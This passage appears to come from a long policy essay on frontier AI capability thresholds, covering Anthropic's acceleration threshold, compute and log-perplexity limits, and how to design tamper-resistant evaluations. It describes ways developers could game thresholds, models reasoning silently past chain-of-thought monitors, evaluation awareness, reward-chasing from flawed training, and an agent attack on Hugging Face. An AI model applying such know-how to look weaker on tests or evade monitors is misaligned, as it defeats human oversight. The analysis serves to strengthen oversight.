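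On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

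### How "not met" and "met" can both hold

The test in the system card is whether Mythos 5.2 has brought about the required acceleration, while the test in the prospectus is whether the company will "observe or expect" it. If progress now runs at 1.88 times the earlier rate and Anthropic forecasts 2.3 for next year, the company has not observed a doubling but does expect one, which is enough under the policy.

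Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. That strengthens the case for taking expectations into account, because a doubling shows up in the scores only after it has happened.

People who read only the system card would have believed that Anthropic had not reached its threshold, and a day later that was wrong. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion with one sentence in the card about its expectations. It did promise in the card to say more soon about overall trends in acceleration.

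Critics think Anthropic should have gone further. Mowshowitz argues that the company couldn't confidently deny a doubling when about a third of its own refits showed one, and that it should treat Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom he quotes, read METR's report alongside the policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

The refits make it impossible to confidently rule out that the threshold has been met. But they don't give the probability that it has, because under the policy that also depends on the cause of the acceleration, the baseline and the future trend. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Cotra was judging the company on evidence up to October, so her view doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs.

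Anthropic's side of the argument comes mostly from its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement ETV Bharat reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

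That is a serious reason for redacting methods. It is a weaker reason for redacting the final estimates, since "roughly two" would hardly help a competitor. A threshold based on expectations also needs forecasts, which METR lists among the material it was not allowed to communicate. The prospectus doesn't name any future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Outsiders could at least argue about the 1.88 figure, but they can't check the expectation that determined the outcome.

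The prospectus is also an unusual place to announce a safety finding. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the offering could raise up to $64.4 billion for Anthropic and existing shareholders. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk early, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. These motives don't make the determination false, but they make it harder to treat as purely a safety judgment.

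Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the more demanding steps it recommends for the whole industry. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

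### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

OpenAI, by contrast, kept the wording of its cyber threshold. It was still applying the 2025 version of its framework when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, well over a year after that wording was introduced. But the amount of evidence it required before acting varied.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution in February 2026. On 7 August, again as a precaution, it tightened its controls on Astra, and more than three weeks later it confirmed that the model was at Critical. That confirmation came only about seven months after the first precautionary High rating.

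A "cannot rule out" trigger treats uncertain results as if the model had crossed the threshold. Saturated tests then lead to more safeguards, so developers are much less tempted to replace those tests with easier judgments. The drawback, as with any precautionary rating, is that the label is less informative, because it doesn't show whether the model has the dangerous capability or the developer just couldn't rule it out. In Astra's case, OpenAI kept testing and published a second finding, so outsiders eventually learned which it was.

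Precautionary labels in biology have been less informative. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 system card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It has "conservatively treated" earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 as having this ability, and it gives Opus 5 the same label because Opus 5 is generally more capable than those models.

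This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it gives Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 the same label even though one may be much more useful to a weapon-maker than the other. Anthropic says the exact answer matters less once the right protections are in place, and that it may then discuss the question in less detail.

That reasoning assumes the protections work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. During such a gap, the danger depends on what people could do with the unprotected model, which a precautionary label doesn't show. A developer that adopts such a label should therefore keep measuring the capability.

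The label also doesn't show where the next threshold is. Anthropic placed Opus 5 below its threshold for novel weapons partly by comparing it with Mythos 5, so that ruling depends in part on whether the ruling on Mythos 5 was sound. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's cyber assessment of Mythos 5.2, asking what result would have changed the company's mind. Unless Anthropic specifies such a result beforehand, nobody can tell whether the threshold has moved.

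### Evasion or correction

A developer can revise a threshold to escape its own rules or because the old measure was bad. These reasons are easy to confuse because a developer often discovers that a test is too easy only when a model passes it, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from replacing it.

The timing of a revision is therefore weak evidence of evasion on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that evasive developers make 90 per cent of their revisions when a model is near the cutoff, and sincere developers make 60 per cent of theirs at that point. If evasion and sincerity were equally likely beforehand, a revision near the cutoff raises the chance of evasion only to 60 per cent. Now suppose the new rule also clears a model that the old one would have caught, and the developer drops the safeguards. If half of evasive revisions do this but only a tenth of sincere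 ones do, the chance of evasion rises to 88 per cent. This is why a revision's effect on an actual model deserves more attention than its date.

A revision is also easier to judge if someone documented the fault beforehand. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted the broken tasks, so other people can judge whether abandoning the benchmark was justified, which they couldn't do from a general remark about its limits. A developer would give stronger evidence of good faith by reporting both old and new results for one or two models, or by keeping the existing safeguards until an outside reviewer has looked at the change.

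By these signs, Anthropic's move away from automated tests looks mostly like a correction. The tests had saturated, so outsiders would have learned nothing about the later models if Anthropic had kept using them. METR had criticised the neglect of partial acceleration before version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic also gave METR unusually broad access and published conclusions it did not welcome.

The reporting deserves a harsher judgment. The February report treated a missing answer as a no, and the public August report made the acceleration look more safely below the cutoff than the private one did. Both errors favoured the company, which doesn't show that it meant to mislead. But honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way, so later reports are worth checking for the same pattern.

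Anthropic's declaration that it had met the threshold is moderate evidence against evasion, because a company trying to avoid its own rule would be unlikely to announce that the rule applied. But Anthropic had not yet said what would change as a result, so the announcement may have committed it to little. If it now adopts expensive controls that it would not otherwise have adopted, it will look much more as though the threshold is working as intended.

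OpenAI's framework may soon need the same examination. The company was rewriting it in August, between the two findings on Astra. The attack on Hugging Face had exposed a real fault in the old rules, which required safeguards for a High model only before deployment, so there was a reason to change them even though the timing alone looks suspicious. A reader can compare the two versions by asking what each would have required for the research model behind the attack, and for Astra on 7 August.

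## Thresholds set on training compute or pretraining loss

All five checks concern scores from a trained model. Regulators and developers can also set a threshold on a measure taken during training, such as the computing power used or how well the model predicts text. These measures should be harder to distort than test scores, because a model can't underperform on a count of the operations used to train it. But they indicate danger less directly, because neither measures any particular ability.

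### Lines drawn on computing power

Regulators count training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations can match the most advanced models, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which no known model had reached at the time. President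 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. Both thresholds are meant to identify models at or beyond the frontier before anyone has tested them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues for thresholds on compute. More compute has generally brought more capability, developers can calculate the total before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers. But Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to choose safeguards.

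Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training or run it longer on each answer. She prefers thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. Her argument is strongest against fixed thresholds, and developments since 2024 have mostly supported that part of it.

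### How a compute line ages

Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. Anthropic's worked example of a normal year, described earlier, includes a threefold gain in efficiency. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years from now, and with 3.7 × 10^24 a year later. The last figure is below both thresholds.

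IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. If Anthropic's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the count under California's SB 53 does, most of those models are not frontier models under that law. They probably include some that Anthropic protects because they might help people make biological weapons. One model above the threshold is enough to require the company to publish a framework, but the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay below the threshold.

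Compute can also fall from one flagship model to the next. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 operations for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Chips were scarce, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. GPT-4.5 had disappointed despite its size, so high training compute was also a poor sign that a model was dangerous.

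Developers can save compute through distillation, in which they train a model on a stronger model's answers. Training the student may take little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the most compute-intensive work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference. Published research, copied training environments and theft also contribute. All of these let a developer reach a given ability with less compute than the first developer needed.

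Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning as part of training compute, but neither counts the computing a model uses to answer a question. Yet extra run-time computing alone raised the o3 preview's score on ARC Prize's puzzles, as described earlier. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers adopted written-out reasoning and began using more reinforcement learning and run-time computing. These changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

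The Commission can change its threshold as technology changes, but its July 2025 guidelines kept it at 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. That cutoff may be too high to catch dangerous changes, since the brief fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues described can defeat safeguards with far less compute.

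A compute threshold therefore becomes less useful for ruling out danger each year, as models below it become more capable. It can still serve as Heim and Koessler's filter if regulators lower it regularly, but a lower threshold also covers more small companies and more models that are harmless.

### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI has proposed measuring what pretraining achieves instead of what it consumes. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the model's average surprise at the tokens that do come next in a text it hasn't seen:

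log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token k | all earlier tokens)

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its losses on them (the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities) are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30, an average of 0.97. A better model that gives the third token a probability of 0.2, and the other two the same probabilities as before, has an average loss of 0.74. A few hard tokens can therefore account for much of the average loss.

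Raising *e* to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between. In the example, perplexity falls from 2.6 to 2.1. The conversions in the table below also assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for this measure. In base 2, a score of 0.91 would mean about 1.9 options instead of 2.5.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data | Effective choices per token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
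|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

### The proposals of 22 and 30 November 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out in particular areas. Benchmarks saturate every few years, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. He also expects AI to take over more of the research, but progress in pretraining would still show up in the loss whether people or AI had the ideas. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast,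 requires somebody to judge how much acceleration AI has caused.

The test data are a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code. According to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, OpenAI kept its code repository out of GPT-4.5's training data in order to use it for such measurements. Private code is less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki concedes code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

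Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, he asks for an industry standard that specifies a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it". One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

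He did not propose a number or a date for that limit, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also left open what the milestone would be and how it would be measured and verified. On 30 November, OpenAI added that monitorability should be the first criterion for going further, and that limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said it should be used alongside other evaluations.

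Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces four weaknesses that Pachocki lists himself:

- Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It doesn't register advances outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

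The last weakness makes it hard to choose a limit. If the floor is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the avoidable part, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.30, the same step reduces it by only about a sixth, from 0.46 to 0.38. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

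The proposed scale also has little track record as a forecast. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. His column of abilities is retrospective and covers a period when almost everything about the models was improving. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. That may be a good reason for caution at that level, but hardly any result could contradict the prediction.

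### Seven times faster since February

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and finds a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

A developer at 0.76 would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the earlier pace, but less than five months at the later pace. Anyone who used the trend up to 2025 to estimate how long a limit of 0.70 would last would have been badly wrong.

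The break doesn't show that AI has started to drive the progress. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once, in a model from around March 2026. A company catching up in this way will improve unusually fast for a while, even without help from AI. OpenAI similarly credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If the catch-up explanation is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, so the next few models should help to test it.

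A change in measurement could also have distorted the trend. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, so GPT-4o would look worse than it was and part of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

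### More capability at the same loss

If developers had agreed on a limit on pretraining loss in 2023, they could have complied with it and still produced the reasoning models of the next two years. IT之家 reports the figures that Kaplan compared. The capability scores are from AECI, Anthropic's index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
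| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. The new tokenizer can't explain this, since GPT-4o, the first model in the comparison, already used it. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

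The flat stretch lasted until the end of 2025. thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 and GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, at 155 on its own index. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other work after pretraining.

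The limit isn't much safer even if, as Pachocki could argue, these techniques only brought out abilities that pretraining had already created. In 2023, a regulator could have judged a loss of 0.90 only by what GPT-4 could do at about that level. That level was later enough for o3, so the regulator would have underestimated what was possible by at least two years of progress in elicitation. A safety buffer would have had to cover techniques that nobody had yet tried at scale.

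A loss limit would register some gains that a compute line misses, and the reverse is also true:

| Source of the gain | Training compute | Base-model loss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run | Rises | Falls |
| More efficient pretraining | Need not rise | Falls |
| Distillation after pretraining | Rises slightly | No change |
| Reinforcement learning | Rises, if the rule counts it | No change |
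| Longer reasoning at run time | No change | No change |

The effect of reinforcement learning also differs between skills. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where software can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and much of hacking. A developer held to a limit on pretraining loss could therefore keep improving its models quickly in cybersecurity and AI research, two areas the frameworks treat as dangerous.

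### Choosing the data, the tokenizer and the stopping point

A developer that wants to stay within a loss limit needs its model's loss to remain above the agreed number. Contamination, which usually helps a developer, works against it here. If the test code leaks into training, the loss falls and the developer reaches the limit too early, so it has a good reason to keep the test data clean. It is tempted instead to make the model look worse at predicting text than it is.

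A developer could avoid a limit on pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI's code, by changing the training data. If it replaced some of the code with scientific papers, the model would become worse at predicting OpenAI's code and better at biology. The developer could then teach the model to program through reinforcement learning. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma to measure perplexity separately in 546 domains of English and code, because a score on one kind of text may not carry over to others. A limit based on many kinds of text would be harder to avoid this way than one based on a single company's code.

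Changing the tokenizer can move a model's loss per token across a limit without changing what the model has learned. Suppose a model crosses the limit when its loss falls below 0.70 per token, and it scores 0.69 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 690. If another tokenizer splits the file into 950 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 690/950, or about 0.73, and the model no longer crosses the limit. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes removes this effect, because the tokenizer doesn't change the number of bytes.

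Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte as a measure of pretraining loss when he published a score for the company's MAI-2 Base model. The model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, which he described as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi, who quotes him, notes that the two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's data and already used the same tokenizer. Suleyman called that access a special case. The two models therefore offer an unusual chance to test the measure. If they received the same further training and one became far more capable, equal loss would be a poor indicator of equal potential.

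The rule must also specify when the developer measures the loss. Suppose a developer stops pretraining at 0.705, records that figure, and then trains the model on more text in a stage it calls something else. The loss may fall well below 0.70 without any recorded breach. Even an honest developer may find the boundary unclear, because progress in algorithms can blur the distinction between phases of training, as Pachocki himself accepts. Developers also usually reduce the size of each training update towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, so a copy saved before that point has a higher loss.

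### Why lower loss need not mean higher accuracy

The model's confidence also affects the score. At Google DeepMind, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed a simple case in which a model chooses between two answers with the same confidence every time:

log-perplexity = −a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

Here *a* is how often the model is right, and *c* is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. Three invented models show what can happen:

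| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 0.44 |
| C | 85% | 85% | 0.42 |

Model C has a lower loss than model B but is right less often. Models A and B could give identical answers, since they differ only in how confident they are. A developer could turn A into B by scaling down the numbers from which the model calculates its probabilities, without changing any of its first choices. An evaluator who could adjust the model's confidence before scoring would easily undo the change, but one who received only the final loss wouldn't know about it.

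Veličković and colleagues also prove a result about a broad class of language models. If such a model can confidently copy some sequence correctly at any length, then at sufficient length there is another sequence that it copies wrongly, with a log-perplexity close to that of the correctly copied one. This happens because log-perplexity averages the loss over every token. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 per cent, its loss on that token is 6.9. Over 10,000 tokens, that adds 0.0007 to the average, even if the whole answer depends on that token. The researchers saw the same effect in a small model trained for copying and, less cleanly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

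The paper is about choosing between models, not pacing the industry, and appeared nine months before Pachocki's proposal. It shows that small differences in loss can mislead, and a limit depends on small differences. It doesn't show that lower loss usually goes with lower ability, and across OpenAI's models lower loss has broadly gone with higher ability. The paper also found that a shift between the training data and the test data was a main cause of bad choices in practice. Such a shift is likely when other developers measure their models on OpenAI's code.

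### The replies for and against

Supporters mostly defend perplexity as one measure among several. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track" and asked other companies to publish theirs. Scores needn't be comparable between companies at first, thezvi adds, because outsiders can already learn something from the trend within one company's models. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This is the best argument for preferring loss to compute, since a model that reaches 0.70 counts the same even if training it took a tenth of the usual operations.

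Boaz Barak of OpenAI defends the proposal by describing a feedback loop in which good ideas lower the loss and models with lower loss produce better ideas. He argues that companies shouldn't speed up this loop faster than they can learn to monitor and control the results. This is a reason to slow the loop down whether or not loss is the best way to measure it. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at research, so the loop could continue even if the loss stayed the same.

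*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. IT之家 reports that he warned loss would be easy to game and that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores or behave in ways its developer didn't intend. OpenAI blamed such rewards for some of the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face.

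Kaplan also cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger models are better behaved, a limit on pretraining could have a safety downside. He concedes that evaluation awareness makes these figures harder to interpret, and the earlier evidence on Fable 5.2 makes that a serious concern.

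Kaplan partly agrees with OpenAI about monitorability. He accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. A loss limit makes most sense for the narrower purpose of keeping models monitorable. Long written reasoning makes a model more capable, but a monitor can read it. If silent reasoning depends mainly on pretraining, loss could indicate when such monitors will stop working, even though it is a poor measure of overall capability. Researchers could check this by comparing models with different losses on problems they must solve without writing anything down.

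Kaplan would rather combine capability benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. But benchmarks saturate, and the estimates of Anthropic's own acceleration were too imprecise to settle whether it had doubled. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. A fixed waiting period doesn't depend on a score, so a developer would gain nothing by training the model to look weaker.

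## How to set a threshold that stays informative

Even with waiting periods, most rules about dangerous capabilities will need a test. Whoever writes the rule can make that test harder to train against by controlling who sees the questions, how much a developer learns from each run, how long the questions stay in use and who does the testing.

### Public thresholds and private questions

Developers need to know the threshold in advance so they can prepare safeguards, and the public needs to know it to hold developers to it, but neither needs to see the test questions. If the questions stay private, a developer can't train on them, whether on purpose or through text collected from the web, and will find it harder to build practice environments that copy the test.

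ARC Prize divides its puzzles into public, semi-private and fully private sets. The fully private set is for competition entries that run offline, and leading developers don't hand over their weights for such a contest. As a compromise, ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set through the developers' own online services. Each run makes that set a little less private, because the puzzles pass through the developers' servers, where a dishonest developer could store them and work out the answers.

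Government testers have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute keeps details of its methods confidential to make manipulation harder, but if a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every task. An institute could run the weights on its own computers instead, but developers would then have to trust the institute to protect their most valuable asset.

FrontierMath shows how a funder can weaken a private test. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score for o3, and some mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a holdout set, which OpenAI hadn't seen, would allow an independent check. No one has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but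 outsiders couldn't verify that it kept it. A holdout set is a better safeguard than a promise, but a small one detects only large inflation, because with 50 problems the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones, and Epoch took about a year and a half to publish a corrected FrontierMath. Test owners can reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect a random sample of the questions still in use and by publishing all questions after retiring them.

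### Limiting what each score gives away

Scores reveal something about the answers even when the questions stay private. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a machine learning contest's leaderboard. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages.

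On a leaderboard of 4,000 answers, a list combined from 800 random lists would score roughly 60 per cent. It would score 50 per cent on any other questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The attack greatly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard, while scores under their own method, the Ladder, stayed within the error expected from chance.

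The Ladder works as follows:

1. The test owner chooses a step size, such as 2 percentage points.
2. A developer submits a model, and the owner calculates its error rate without revealing it.
3. If the error rate is lower than the last announced one by more than a step, the owner rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it. The owner always announces the first result.
4. Otherwise, the owner repeats the last announced figure.

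Here is an invented run with a step of 2 points:

| Submission | True error rate on the test | Must be below | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | – | 42% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 40% | 42% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 38% | 40% |
| 5 | 36.7% | 38% | 36% |
| 6 | 35.1% | 34% | 36% |

The developer sees only three different figures in six submissions, and can't tell that the sixth model did better than the fifth. With this step size, the announced figure can fall only about 50 times, no matter how often the developer submits, so the developer can't learn much about individual questions.

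Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n questions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard under attack. Ignoring constant factors, with 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the formulas give about 16 points for the Ladder and 50 for the ordinary leaderboard. With 20 submissions and 200 questions, both give more than 30 points. Most tests for dangerous capabilities are about that small, so the guarantee doesn't help with them, and the owner also has to limit the number of submissions.

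A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically from how much two models' results differ across the questions. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed. The method therefore did entrants little harm, but because the contest had little overfitting to begin with, the result doesn't show how much the Ladder can prevent.

A developer could also evade the limit by submitting under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require a test ten times as long. Test owners should therefore treat all of a company's teams and model variants as one entrant.

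If a developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, the Ladder can track that score instead of the error rate. But it reports the best result so far, whereas a threshold decision concerns the model that people are about to use. I would use the Ladder only for practice runs during development and base the decision on questions that no earlier run has used. The drawback is that an honest safety team also gets less feedback, for example about whether a change in training has reduced a dangerous ability.

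### Replacing questions without moving the cutoff

Private questions eventually leak, and they become too easy as models improve. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, so a test that its owner renews every two years may be useless for most of those two years.

New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so the owner has to adjust the cutoff. Suppose a model last trained before either set existed scores 60 per cent on the old questions and 54 per cent on the new ones. On the Rasch curve, the new questions are about 0.25 logits harder, so a cutoff of 44 per cent on the old set corresponds to about 38 per cent on the new one. If the owner left the cutoff at 44 per cent, some models that reached it on the old set would fall below it on the new one and no longer need safeguards.

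Old models are better for this adjustment than the newest one, and several give a better estimate than one. The newest model may have practised on the old questions, which would make the new ones look harder than they are and lead the owner to lower the cutoff too far. The owner also has to keep the old models running and pay experts to write questions, which is expensive in biology and cybersecurity.

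### Tests that fail for different reasons

Using several tests helps much less if a single change in training can lower all the scores. Suppose each of three tests misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of dangerous models will get past all three. But suppose the developer left cyber training out of 10 per cent of the dangerous models, and all three tests miss them as a result. The combined miss rate is then at least 10 per cent, and a fourth test of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

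The tests should therefore differ in what they demand. A cyber assessment could ask a model to find flaws in source code, attack a simulated network and take a test after fine-tuning. The first two kinds of test gave different impressions of how far Claude Opus 5 was behind Mythos 5. More tests also bring more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models and one high score is enough to trigger safeguards, three independent tests will flag 27 per cent of them.

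It also helps to choose tasks on which a model can improve only by getting better at the skill that matters. A multiple-choice score can rise through practice with the format, whereas a model that takes over an unfamiliar network has shown much of the relevant skill. But a low score rules out danger only if the model would have to master the task before it could do harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this argument fails if the model can do harm by an unexpected route. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents got in partly with leaked credentials, which a test of writing exploits from scratch would have missed.

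Realistic tasks are expensive, so testers tend to use few of them. With 20 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 50 per cent is about 22 points either way. An assessment therefore needs many cheaper tasks for precision, and a few realistic ones to check how well scores on the cheaper tasks reflect performance on realistic work.

### Testers who don't answer to the people training the model

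Outside testers have less reason than the developer to stop testing once they get a convenient result. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it wanted to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports its claim.

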